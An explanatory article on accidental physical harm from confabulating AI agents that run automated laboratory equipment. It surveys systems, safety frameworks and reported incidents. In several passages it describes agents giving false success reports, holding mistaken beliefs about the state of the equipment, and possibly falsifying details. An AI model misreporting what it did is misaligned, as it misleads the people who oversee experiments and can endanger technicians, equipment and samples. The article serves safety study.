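# Accidental Physical Harm from Confabulating AI Agents in Automated Laboratories

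## How an AI agent comes to operate laboratory equipment

Laboratory automation uses machines and software for experimental work that people would otherwise do by hand, such as measuring liquids, moving sample plates and reading instruments. Laboratories have automated parts of their work for decades, and since 2023 researchers have also been connecting this equipment to language models, the technology behind chatbots. A language model connected in this way can work as an AI agent, repeatedly calling a tool, reading the result and choosing its next action. Its tools may include a literature search, a calculator, a robot arm and a heater.

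Language models sometimes state falsehoods as fact, which researchers call confabulation or, more often, hallucination. Neither term implies an intent to deceive. A false statement that would mislead a reader in a chat window can, in an automated laboratory, set the volume a robot dispenses or the temperature a heater reaches, and so injure someone, break a machine or ruin a sample.

### Automation before language models

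A liquid handler, a robot that measures and moves liquids between tubes or plates, does much of the physical work in an automated laboratory. It follows a protocol, which lists the ordered steps, materials, quantities and settings of an experiment. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller et al., 2026) describes how one is set up. A specialist programs the machine in the vendor's software, calibrates it for the deck layout and container shapes, and adjusts the pipetting by trial and error. The laboratory then runs that routine many times. Repeating a fixed routine is inflexible, but it has a safety benefit because people have watched the routine work before they rely on it.

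In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines run them, and the results guide the next choice. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. King's own robot Adam later tested hypotheses about yeast genes, and its successor Eve screened compounds for possible drugs, using each round of results to choose which compounds to test next. Adam represented its hypotheses in formal logic and assigned each a probability. Such a program can reach wrong conclusions, but it works only with things its programmers defined.

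A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that users operate remotely through software. Customers of Emerald Cloud Lab, for example, specify experiments and receive the data on their own computers. Staff on site may still set up the machines and carry plates between them. A cloud laboratory need not be self-driving, since a person can choose every experiment.

A language model adds flexibility to all this. It can turn a request in everyday words into a protocol, look up how an unfamiliar instrument works, write the program and respond when a run goes wrong. But the laboratory then runs instructions that nobody has run before, and the model may write them differently each time.

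### From a request to a moving machine

Suppose a researcher types a harmless request: dilute the salt solution in tube A tenfold and measure its conductivity. (Conductivity, the ease with which a liquid carries electric current, rises with the amount of dissolved salt.)

The request doesn't specify a final volume or which tube should receive the mixture, so the agent must ask or assume. AutoLabs, a system built at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025, *AutoLabs*), uses a separate agent to restate the experiment and ask the user about ambiguities. An agent can already introduce a false statement at this stage if it asserts, without having checked, that tube A holds five millilitres when the tube is nearly empty.

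The agent then writes the protocol. To make one millilitre of a tenfold dilution, it should combine 100 microlitres of the salt solution with 900 of water, because 100/1,000 is one tenth. If it writes 1,000 microlitres of water instead, the fraction is 100/1,100, or one eleventh, and the solution is about 9% too weak, though both versions of the protocol read equally well. AutoLabs passes this arithmetic to ordinary Python functions, and another agent then checks the finished steps. Panapitiya and colleagues added this check after observing that the model could lose track of its initial instructions in long conversations.

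The protocol must then become code. In some systems the model writes the program itself, and in others it fills in a short structured record that conventional software converts into a call to a particular tool. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) describes the second arrangement for a machine that deposits thin films one atomic layer at a time. AutoLabs goes furthest in keeping the model away from the hardware. It uses fixed rules to write the final file for the robot, because its developers judged that a language model might still make mistakes in a long file. These rules prevent the model from introducing errors at this step, but they don't correct earlier ones. If the model has already specified 1,000 microlitres instead of 900, the rules will put the wrong volume in the file.

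A driver, the software that connects a computer to a device, then turns the code into the instrument's own commands. There is no common standard for these interfaces. *LAP* (2026), a proposal for a shared language between agents and instruments, points out that vendors' interfaces differ in their commands, the data they return and how they handle safety. An agent that has learned one instrument may therefore make plausible but false claims about another.

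The machine then turns the command into physical action, a step engineers call actuation. Whether a command is sound now depends on what is on the bench. In an example from Delley and colleagues at Google, their agent proposed lowering eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The code was valid, but the tips spanned at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long. A simulation rejected the move before the robot could attempt it, and the agent switched to seven tips.

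After the motion, the instrument returns a readback, which is a measurement or status value sent in response to a command. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) describes an agent that operates a microscope that images surfaces at the scale of atoms. The software returns both the result of each command and the linked measurements before the agent decides what to do next. This is good practice because an instrument can report a command as completed without having delivered any liquid. An agent can confuse completion with delivery, misread a number or supply a reading that the instrument never sent. Human supervision is still needed even with these measurements. During one run with this microscope, a human operator had to correct the agent's choice of a gradual ramp, which made each shaking step far longer than the agent had planned.

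Last, the agent reports that the solution is now at one tenth of its original strength and gives its conductivity. If the pump jammed, or the agent never sent the command, this is a false success report. The report itself moves no equipment, but it goes into the record, and whoever plans the next experiment will start from it. Models already write laboratory notebook entries. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026) quotes Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, who describes first seeing one as a "really wild moment".

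### Coscientist and ChemCrow

Two systems from 2023 established the pattern. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), by a group mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, presented Coscientist. The system used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, which could issue commands to search the web, run Python code, consult technical documentation, and carry out an experiment. The experiment command could drive a small liquid handler made by Opentrons or send instructions to Emerald Cloud Lab.

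The early tasks were playful, such as colouring alternate rows of a plate. In the hardest one, Coscientist had to design and run two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms, using a heating and shaking module that Opentrons had released after GPT-4's training data ended. It looked up the chemistry, calculated the volumes and wrote the program, but used the wrong name for one of the module's functions. It then consulted the documentation and corrected the name. The corrected program ran, with people still moving the plates by hand, and analysis found the intended product of each reaction.

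That wrong name was about as harmless as a false statement about a device can be, because software generally cannot run a function that does not exist. But a wrong volume or temperature causes no such error if it is within the range the machine accepts.

*ChemCrow* (2023) introduced a system of the same name, which linked a language model to a set of chemistry tools and to RoboRXN, a remotely operated synthesis platform at IBM. The system planned and ran four syntheses there. The platform checked each procedure first and reported problems such as "not enough solvent", and ChemCrow revised the procedure until it passed. The paper presents this as easing concerns about laboratory safety. Its examples don't fully support that claim, because they concern whether the robot could execute a procedure, and a procedure can pass that check and still be chemically wrong. According to *A review of large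 language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, human evaluators scored ChemCrow 9.24 out of 10 against 4.79 for GPT-4 alone, but its developers still warned that gaps in its chemical knowledge could lead to inaccurate answers.

### How widely agents operate equipment in 2026

Three years later, agents run many more kinds of instruments. *LabApprentice* (2026) lists liquid handlers, synthesis platforms and atomic force microscopes among those already in use with language-model agents. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks have had a model design experiments for a robot-run laboratory, as reported in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is testing a common driver standard with laboratories whose agents coordinate liquid handlers, robot arms and plate readers.

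Two small polls give no indication that AI agents run many laboratory benches unattended. SelectScience's *Survey highlights growing role of AI in modern life science laboratories* (2026) reports a January 2026 poll of 113 life-science professionals by the software vendor Cenevo. Only 5% reported AI agents in full production, while 27% were exploring or piloting them. The question covered agents of every kind, including those that do not operate instruments, so the share that operates equipment is presumably smaller. In a poll by the Pistoia Alliance (2026), an industry association, at its European conference, 13% of respondents saw value from AI in automating workflows and experiments, and 1% saw value in the wet laboratory, where people handle liquids and samples. However, perceived value is a poor measure of use.

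People also remain involved by design. R&D World describes a product from the software company Benchling in which the AI drafts the method, pauses while a human does the bench work, and resumes when the data arrive. According to the Chinese newspaper report *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), Google calls its system a research prototype, and its scientists still review the plans and supervise the robot.

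### Confabulation and other faults

Many laboratory failures have nothing to do with language models. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the ordinary problems of biology. When Coscientist sent a caffeine sample to the cloud laboratory, an air bubble entered the instrument with the liquid, which was a mechanical fault. If a conductivity probe has drifted and the agent accurately passes on its reading, the report is false because of the sensor. Misuse is a separate category because a person wants the harmful result. In confabulation, the model itself introduces the falsehood by stating something that its instructions, records and readings do not support.

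In practice the categories overlap. Delley and colleagues asked an agent to dilute four dyes in repeated twofold steps, a task similar to the salt request. A plate reader, which measures how much light each well absorbs, showed that three of the dyes were being diluted by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5 at each step. The agent noticed the discrepancy and suggested poor mixing as the cause. A human operator then watched video of the run and found that the pipette tips were at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected and where some tips were partly blocked because they pressed against the plastic. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and changed the mixing, the average factors were between 1.92 and 1.99.

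The agent did not confabulate in this episode. It reported the liquid shortfall honestly and offered its explanation as a hypothesis. But it had also accepted the default tip height that caused the shortfall, so a count of "AI errors" might reasonably include the episode. Accident totals for automated laboratories will depend on how the people counting classify cases like this.

### Four kinds of harm, and why commands are worse than sentences

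Injury is harm to a person's body, such as when a moving arm strikes a technician or someone picks up a hot vessel that the record lists as cool. A release is the escape of a substance from its container as a spill, vapour or fine spray, which may close the room even if nobody is hurt. Damage to equipment includes collisions, overheating and contaminated instruments. Loss of samples or materials can be serious when a sample came from a patient or took months to grow. One event can cause several of these harms at once. The failed dye dilution wasted some food colouring, water and time, whereas the eight tips would have struck the trough if they had gone down.

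A false sentence becomes more dangerous when it turns into a command, partly because a person may no longer check it before it is carried out. A chemist who sees "1,000 microlitres of water" in a draft can stop and check the arithmetic. A liquid handler dispenses the water, and will do so in all 96 wells of a plate if the program loops over them. No command will take the extra water out again. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how an error can pass from a decision in text into an invalid calculation, an expensive simulation or a physical experiment. The paper sorts agents into four levels by the widest loop of action and feedback they can complete without a mandatory human step. At the lowest level, a person or a fixed workflow stands between the agent and every consequential action. From the third level up, the loop includes real experiments, so a mistaken sentence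 can reach the bench without anyone reading it.

Hardware does expose some falsehoods that would go unnoticed in conversation. A call to a missing function stops the program, and a plate reader measurement shows that a dilution is wrong. Most such checks would miss the error in the salt example, because the robot can dispense 1,000 microlitres and the tube can hold it. The conductivity reading would be low, but the agent or a person would notice the error only by comparing the reading with the value expected from a true tenfold dilution.

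## Four views on what should keep people and equipment safe

The wrong volume in the salt example is within the range the robot accepts, so something else has to catch the error or make it harmless. Researchers disagree about what that should be. Some would hold agents back until better safeguards exist, while others would put hard limits between the model and the machine. The companies that develop the models favour letting agents operate real instruments under expert supervision. An older tradition starts from the laboratory and treats the agent as one more of its many sources of error. Few people hold only one of these views, and much of the argument is about which defence to rely on most.

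### Hold back autonomy until the safeguards are ready

Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risks of AI scientists* that developers "must prioritize risk control over autonomous capabilities". They reason that a procedure can look correct and still be unsafe. For example, an agent can follow every step of a synthesis properly and still produce a toxic gas, a danger that an experienced chemist often foresees but the agent may not. Screening each answer for harmful content won't solve the problem, because an action can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Tang and colleagues therefore want evaluators to judge an agent's decisions and actions as well as the accuracy of what it writes.

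They also explain why a model that has read a great deal of chemistry may lack this judgement. Researchers publish their results, but there is little structured data on how they worked, including which tools they used and in what order. A model trained on papers learns mostly from the finished account. This is probably the article's strongest point, because reading more papers would not close that gap.

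The framework has three parts. Human regulation would require developers to obtain certification and users to earn a licence through training and a test. Committees with expertise in AI safety would review autonomous research, much as ethics boards review clinical studies. Agent alignment means training the agent to act as people intend and in ways that suit the laboratory, using records of expert workflows and experts' feedback on whole sequences of actions. Under the third part, agent regulation and environmental feedback, developers would restrict what an agent can do and let it practise in simulation, and they might require experts to approve its use of critical tools.

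*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (2024), an earlier version of the article, proposed recording every session under the user's licence, which reviewers could revoke for irresponsible use. The 2025 version protects laboratories' privacy by relying on anonymised usage patterns and reserving detailed outside review for critical incidents. This weakens accident prevention, because outside reviewers might never learn of a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

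Until better safeguards exist, Tang and colleagues recommend closer expert supervision and limiting autonomous work to well-characterised, lower-risk tasks. They would give an agent a wider range of tasks as it met safety targets. They accept that more thorough checks slow the work down.

The article illustrates its dangers with hypothetical cases, such as an explosion after an agent chooses the wrong reaction parameters, and presents no record of real accidents. It also exempts "robustly designed" systems with comprehensive safety measures and domain expertise, so a developer could accept the whole argument and claim that their own system is exempt. Tang and colleagues answer that existing benchmarks for scientific safety test only whether a model refuses malicious requests. A model that refuses them all could still specify a wrong volume, such as 1,000 microlitres instead of 900.

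### Put the limits outside the model

A different approach is to assume that the plan will sometimes be wrong and to build the laboratory so that a wrong plan does little damage. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework from a group of Chinese universities and institutes, takes this position most firmly, treating hallucination as "a persistent architectural requirement rather than a temporary limitation". A language model works from statistical patterns, so it can produce a well-formed command that is physically dangerous. If separate software and hardware check each command against stated limits, nobody has to predict which falsehood the model will produce. The same checks can block a dangerous command caused by a programmer's bug or a mistyped number, and they stay in place when the laboratory changes models.

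People who run large scientific instruments have reached a similar conclusion. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on agents in use at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. They regard an agent as a "fallible operator" and would not rely on it as a safety controller. Written instructions can't enforce safety limits because the model may misinterpret them. They recommend putting limits on movement, speed and exposure in the equipment's built-in software or control system wherever possible, which should reject out-of-range requests before they reach the hardware.

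The control software behind one of their tools, for example, has a single slot for operations that change the instrument's state, and a running scan occupies that slot. If the agent tries to move a motor during a scan, the software rejects the command. The agent can still read the motor's position, because readings don't need the slot.

Du and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this protection. It covers only commands that pass through that software, which cannot detect an operator moving the motor by hand or a second program controlling the same device. The tool also doesn't ask anyone to confirm a command. The program that runs the agent is responsible for that, and if its developers leave out the confirmation step, the machine will move without review.

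In *Osprey*, Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025) use human approval as a central safeguard. They built their framework at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where it runs in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator. They argue that when an agent plans only one step at a time, early errors can spread and operators have few natural points to intervene. Their software writes the complete plan first, and operators can edit or reject individual steps. Analyses that only read data run freely, but commands that change the control system need a person's approval under the facility's policy.

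Plan review is a weaker barrier than a fixed hardware limit. Operators can turn it on with a typed command, so its use depends partly on them, and a reviewer may approve an error that looks plausible. *Safe-SDL* also warns that oversight of faster and more complex systems could become approval without real scrutiny.

The main weakness of outside limits is that they catch only what someone thought to specify. *Safe-SDL* traces incidents in automated laboratories to gaps in the stated operating conditions, inadequate sensors and weak validation of the agent's procedures. It gives no sources for its list, so the list can't show how common each cause is. But all three are failures in the checks themselves, so the checks need as much scrutiny as the model.

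### Let agents use real instruments under expert supervision

Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with outside laboratories to connect their models to equipment. The safety argument for this is that an agent monitoring a run can detect problems that a fixed program would ignore, and can sometimes fix them. Anthropic supports this argument with projects that use its common driver standard, the Model Hardware Standard. At the University of Washington, an agent monitors a reaction that copies DNA and stops it at the right moment. At QuEra, a quantum computer company, an agent developed a controller for lasers that must hold a very precise frequency. When a laser loses that frequency, the controller restores it without human help 99.3% of the time.

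That figure describes a controller the agent developed, so it is weak evidence of how well a model would respond to an unfamiliar fault. In another test, Claude adjusted a laser, checked the beam through a camera and tried again until it understood the effect of its adjustments. It then wrote a fixed script that aligned the laser without further reasoning by the model. This is a promising way to use an agent, because people can test a script before they rely on it, as they have long done with liquid-handler routines. Even so, QuEra's controller needs help about once in every 140 attempts, which may be acceptable when a laser has drifted off frequency but would be alarming when a vessel is overheating.

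Agents also misread faults. When protein samples foamed at the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to guide Claude to recognise the resulting errors as physical failures, not software bugs. Anthropic says Claude learns about the physical world through text and images, and that the limits of its physical reasoning still require expert oversight. Supporters of learning from use can cite this case, since a test written away from the lab might not have included foaming. Anthropic plans to build further safety evaluations with its partners before it releases the standard openly. A critic could reply that the partners will, in effect, already have tested the agents on their own samples and instruments by then.

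The scientific benefit is clearer in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). In this project with Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 used the results of each round of experiments to plan the next. Reactions in small wells often get less oxygen than reactions in test tubes and mix differently, so researchers have to test a recipe on the equipment that will run it. According to the abstract of the accompanying paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the automated system handled every stage from experimental design to new hypotheses. But OpenAI's announcement notes that people still had to oversee protocol improvements and reagent handling. Software also checked that the robots could physically carry out each design before the experiment ran.

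Both companies sell the models they describe, and most of the projects they chose to present went well. Neither reports how many faults its agents missed, which a laboratory would need to know before relying on an agent to notice trouble.

### Treat it as laboratory and machine safety

*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) compares these laboratories with other autonomous technologies, including self-driving cars. It argues that safety must become a central concern of research as the laboratories take on more kinds of chemical process, because accidents could range from near misses to catastrophic failures. The comparison is useful because a laboratory's safety, like a car's, depends on its equipment and the people in it as well as its software. If a robot dispenses the wrong volume, the harm depends on what the liquid is, how much there is, who is nearby and whether anything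 stops the machine. A guard around a robot arm can protect a technician whether the fault is a confabulated command or an electrical failure.

Tobias and Wahab (2025), of the American research organisation MITRE, use a five-level scale of laboratory autonomy in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*. Other researchers adapted the scale from the one for vehicles. Tobias and Wahab place most current self-driving laboratories at level 3, where the system completes repeated cycles of experiments and needs people only for anomalies. They consider supervising a machine that works with hazardous materials "essentially a minor extension of traditional laboratory safety". They add that self-driving laboratories typically handle small quantities, which limits the scale of most incidents. Organisms are an exception because they can multiply after they escape.

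This approach can draw on established engineering practice. For robots that work unattended or close to people, *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* calls for a formal safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe for a stated use. It also recommends monitoring the robots' speed and distance from people, limiting the force of any contact, and confirming that the stop functions work.

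The abstract of *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* concentrates on the accidents these laboratories could have. It leaves out an argument that would be natural for this camp, that automation keeps people away from hazards because robots can handle toxic or flammable chemicals in their place. Tobias and Wahab do expect a safety benefit, but their reason is that people get tired and lose concentration, so a self-driving laboratory could make fewer mistakes than they do. They offer no accident rates to support this.

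Automation can also add hazards. Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Chemist Eye*, point out that a fire that starts near a mobile robot could be more severe because these robots carry flammable lithium batteries. Their monitoring system uses cameras to look for fires, workers without protective equipment and workers who may have had an accident. The last two checks would be of little use if automation had already removed people from the room.

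"Minor extension" seems too mild, partly because of Tobias and Wahab's own example. In it, faulty AI-written code causes a cloud laboratory to mislabel or misload materials, and a noxious product forms. The people who understand the experiment are somewhere else, so they are less likely to intervene in time. Traditional laboratory safety relies on a trained person being there to recognise the signs of trouble. It also works best when people know the procedure in advance, whereas an agent may write a new one for every request. Tobias and Wahab propose that knowledgeable people approve every plan and all the code, with the help of plain-language summaries. The system would have to prevent any changes after approval.

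### Where the views are compatible

A laboratory can combine much of what the four views recommend. The Advanced Photon Source has agents working with real instruments, and Du and colleagues recommend both outside limits and human confirmation of consequential or irreversible actions. The Ginkgo project came fairly close to the cautious start that Tang and colleagues recommend. It used one protein and one well-studied type of reaction, with software checks beforehand and people overseeing the reagents. *Safe-SDL* would expand an agent's autonomy in stages, as Tang and colleagues would, and would reduce it automatically after an incident.

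The views are harder to reconcile once an experiment is running. Tobias and Wahab would lock the plan after a person approves it, but agents are valuable to Anthropic's partners partly because they can adjust settings as conditions change. Du and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent adapts within bounds that people have already approved. This should work well for focusing a microscope, where people know which adjustments are safe, but it helps less with a reaction that nobody has run before.

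The views also differ on when to gather evidence of safety. Tang and colleagues want it before an agent gets more freedom, while Anthropic expects to gather some of it through use. The disagreement matters little when the worst outcome is a foamy protein sample, but much more when the materials are toxic or explosive. Neither side gives a measurable threshold at which learning through use becomes too dangerous.

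### The questions in dispute

Tang and colleagues write about the risk of explosions and mistakes with pathogens, while Tobias and Wahab expect most accidents to be contained because the quantities involved are small. These views differ less than they seem to, since a rare accident can still be severe. Deciding between them would require counting both incidents and the hours of operation in which they occurred, as *Safe-SDL* proposes. A lack of published accidents is weak evidence of safety because, as Tobias and Wahab observe, scientific papers seldom discuss laboratory safety.

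Another dispute is whether better models will remove the errors. Tang and colleagues believe that training on expert workflows would help, whereas *Safe-SDL* plans for hallucination to continue. Both could be right, because training could reduce errors without eliminating them. Some errors also come from missing information. If nobody has recorded that tube A is nearly empty and no sensor can detect it, even an excellent model has no way to find out, though better training might lead it to report that the information is missing.

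People also disagree about how far to trust an agent's reports. The benefits that Anthropic describes depend on agents recognising faults and describing them correctly. Du and colleagues insist that an agent's claim to have finished must never replace the record of what the equipment did. They argue for checking that record after an interruption because the instrument may have accepted a command without replying. An agent that assumes the instrument did not accept the command and sends it again could dispense a liquid twice. Tobias and Wahab would let a supervisor stop an experiment if the AI falsified details, which they list as evidence of malicious behaviour. But a supervisor could mistake a confabulated success report for malice.

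Outside checks can miss errors such as the extra 100 microlitres of water, which would pass a volume limit, a collision check and probably a hurried human review. Supporters of outside limits can add a rule that recalculates each dilution, and then another for the next kind of error. From the standpoint of laboratory safety, it makes more sense to choose materials and quantities so that an undetected mistake does little harm. That is easy with salt water, but some research requires hazardous materials.

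Finally, nobody has settled how well tests predict behaviour in use. *Safe-SDL* cites poor results on written laboratory-safety benchmarks as evidence that models need outside controls, but written answers are only indirect evidence of what an agent will do with a robot. The paper also proposes letting a system move from constant human monitoring to bounded autonomy after, typically, hundreds of operations without an incident. If the threshold were 300, a system that causes an incident once in every 100 operations would still have about a 5% chance of qualifying. At that rate, it would cause about six incidents in a project as large as Ginkgo's, with 580 plates, if each plate counts as an operation.

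The calculation also assumes that the agent stays the same after the test. Du and colleagues describe systems that switch to a backup model when the main one is unreachable, and they caution that the two may behave differently. They recommend that the system tell the user about the switch or ask a person to approve it. Otherwise, a model that nobody has tested on the instrument could take over halfway through an experiment.

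## What has gone wrong in automated laboratories so far

General searches of the web and of research papers, up to early December 2026, found no injury that anyone has traced to an AI agent's confabulation in a laboratory. The searches did not cover the AI Incident Database, the records of the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, or those of the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, so any of these could contain a case. Laboratories and journalists describe more mundane incidents: jammed racks, spilled samples, broken doors and a lot of spoiled data. Most came from mechanical problems or ordinary programming mistakes.

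### Injuries that people describe but do not document

*Safe-SDL* comes closest to reporting physical danger from an AI's advice. It lists four kinds of incident in self-driving laboratories: reactions that overheated under conditions an AI had recommended, robot collisions, mix-ups that brought incompatible materials together, and departures from protocol that weakened containment in biological work. The paper gives no date, place or reference for any of them, so they can't be included in a count of incidents. It also doesn't say whether the AI that recommended the reaction conditions was a language model.

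*Safe-SDL* also describes a near miss in more detail. An AI planner proposed adding a catalyst all at once, and the software rejected the command because a simulation predicted that the reaction would overheat out of control. The planner then proposed adding the catalyst slowly, which the software accepted. The paper calls the case documented but doesn't identify the reaction or give a date, and the account reads more like a worked example than an incident report.

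In *LabSafety Bench*, a test of what language models know about laboratory hazards, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) include a diagram of a hypothetical accident caused by a hallucination. A technician is mixing chemicals that give off toxic gas, and the model warns of a spill and a blocked exit but misses the gas. The real accident they cite is a 2023 ethanol explosion at a company in Visakhapatnam, India. They attribute it to static electricity and say that it mainly involved conventional risks.

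### Broken equipment

The Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia has a machine that weighs out powder behind a glass door that opens and closes on command. The door has broken more than once because a programmer forgot to include the command to open it, according to a footnote in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024).

No language model was involved in those breakages, but they are still the best real evidence of what a wrong protocol can do to a machine, because an agent that left out the same line would break the same door. The program was missing one command, though all the others were valid.

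Wattoo and colleagues also caused some damage on purpose, to test software that checks commands against safety rules. They built a mock-up with inexpensive robot arms and cardboard or toy devices, and a collaborator edited the programs as a careless beginner might. In one test the two arms collided, and in another a small change to a single coordinate drove a vial into the surface below and broke it. These failures were staged, so they shouldn't be counted as accidents, but each took a change of only one or two lines.

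*LabRobFail* (2026) simulates robot failures in a chemistry laboratory, on the grounds that collecting real ones is costly and hazardous. This is sensible, but a simulation can't show how often each failure happens in practice.

### Spoiled samples and misleading data

Lost work is the most common harm in the published accounts. According to *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), the most frequent failures occur when the system attempts something the materials or equipment can't do. A mixture may separate, set into a gel too early or clog the dispenser, or the software may specify a setting outside the instrument's range, and the result is mostly wasted trials.

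A failure can do more damage when nobody notices it. *AEGIS* (2026) points out that a liquid handler runs whatever program it receives, without information about the experiment's purpose. If a step fails silently, the laboratory gets bad data instead of an error message, and the planning software uses that data to choose the next experiments. The air bubble in Coscientist's caffeine run and Google's weak dye dilutions were both failures of this kind, and neither began with a false statement by a model.

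*Safe-SDL* recounts an example from other literature in which an AI-directed synthesis produced the intended compound along with a by-product of the same mass. The mass spectrometer used to check the result initially couldn't tell them apart, so the system treated the synthesis as a success, continued to the next steps and ended with a complex mixture. This was primarily a measurement failure, since the model may have reasoned correctly from the reading it had. The paper classes it as mainly a scientific failure, with no immediate harm to anyone.

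Two other cases involve language models more directly. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites another team's search for a better catalyst, in which a model made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The paper's own agent, by contrast, detected a failed measurement and corrected the problem while adjusting a liquid so that its drops would spread to a chosen degree on a surface. It then concluded, correctly according to the paper, that it probably couldn't reach the target with the available ingredients.

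The second case is closer to confabulation. In *LabApprentice*, the model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote its own programs for a robot arm at the University of Notre Dame. After each experimental step, it had to record what it believed had happened before checking that belief against an instrument. During a four-hour experiment to make a conductive gel, the agent believed the gripper was holding a lid. Camera images showed the lid on the bench, and the agent picked it up again and continued. The mistake did no damage, partly because the object was a lid and partly because the system required the agent to check. A false belief about a hot beaker could have been much more serious.

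### Nights at the A-Lab

Berkeley's A-Lab, which the University of California operates with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes new materials from powders and runs overnight without people. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that work halts when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, because the robots can't always reset themselves. A sleeping graduate student then receives an email and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

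A jam or an empty container can happen whatever software is choosing the experiments, so these alerts say little about the A-Lab's AI agent. They say more about what "no people" means in practice. The corrected account of the A-Lab's first published campaign, as *AI for Science in Space* (2026) reports it, covers 353 experiments over 17 days. People still cleaned the equipment, restocked it and dealt with hardware faults. The laboratory made 36 of the 57 materials it attempted. It would be wrong to count the other 21 as accidents, since an experiment can run perfectly and still fail to produce the hoped-for material. (The correction also revised claims about how many of the materials were new.)

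Halting is usually the right response to a jam, but it isn't always safe, because stopping a robot doesn't cool an oven. Wattoo and colleagues give the example of an arm that stops while holding a volatile substance, which somebody could then bump into. They suggest that the system should instead move to a safe state. A student working from a camera image would need to know whether the system had done so or had only stopped.

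### AutoDNA and the argument over its oversight

On 4 November 2026 the journal *Nature* published an account of AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in everyday language into experiments on DNA. Between them, the agents search the literature, choose reagents, design the protocol, write code, run the hardware and analyse the results. According to *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), the laboratory encoded digital information in DNA and then recovered it accurately, in a cycle of 11,382 hardware operations.

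That number helps explain why people remain necessary. *LabApprentice* calculates that if each operation succeeds 99% of the time, a sequence of 20 succeeds only about 82% of the time. AutoDNA's hardware must be far more reliable than that. But even if only one operation in 10,000 failed, and failures were independent, a cycle of 11,382 operations would have about a 68% chance of at least one failure. A perfect agent would not change this, because pumps and grippers fail too.

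Turner (2026), citing the *Nature* paper in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that the AutoDNA project had a few equipment failures that needed human help. People also built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents and replenished supplies. The demonstrations used only DNA and related molecules, with no cells or animals, which limited the harm a mistake could cause. Turner doesn't say that anyone was hurt, or that a model's false statement caused any of the failures.

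The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks questioned whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight. "It's really important to have the human in the loop," he said in a *Nature* news report quoted by Turner. Lucks worried that a user could set up an operation and then be unable to keep track of it. Haibo Chen, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit steps for human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments.

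Chen's reply concedes much of the point, since it describes safeguards the laboratory would need. AutoDNA already tests the agents' code in a simulation before running it, which can catch mistakes such as measuring a sample before it is in the instrument. People were also evidently close enough to repair the equipment, but someone who comes to fix a broken machine is responding to a fault that is already apparent. Lucks was asking for a person to follow the experiment while it still appears to be going well, who might notice a wrong volume that no machine reports.

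### What the lack of reported injuries can show

The lack of reported injuries is mildly reassuring. Agents have run real equipment since 2023, and a death or an explosion clearly caused by one would probably have made the news. The lack of reports shows little beyond that, because few laboratories use agents this way and nobody seems to have totaled the hours that agents have spent running equipment.

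Suppose agents had run equipment for 10,000 hours without injuring anyone. If the chance of an injury in any one hour is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which is 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. So at the usual 95% level of confidence, the record would still be compatible with a rate as high as one injury about every 3,300 hours. At that rate, a technician who works 2,000 hours a year beside the machines could expect an injury about every 20 months, which no laboratory would accept. The calculation also assumes that every injury becomes public.

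Near misses should be more common than injuries and so more informative, but laboratories have no general duty to publish them. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* pointed out in 2017 that the United States had no standard or comprehensive system for tracking incidents and near misses, even in high-containment laboratories, which handle dangerous microbes. The article compares this with aviation, where in 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people, weeks after another airline's flight had nearly crashed for the same reason. The airline with the near miss had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the rest of the industry.

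Laboratories have missed such warnings too. *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* examines a university explosion that followed several near misses. The day before, researchers had noticed electrostatic sparking in ungrounded metal equipment, including a cracking sound inside a pressure vessel, but nobody investigated the cause. The university had not documented the near misses as lessons or told its other laboratories about them.

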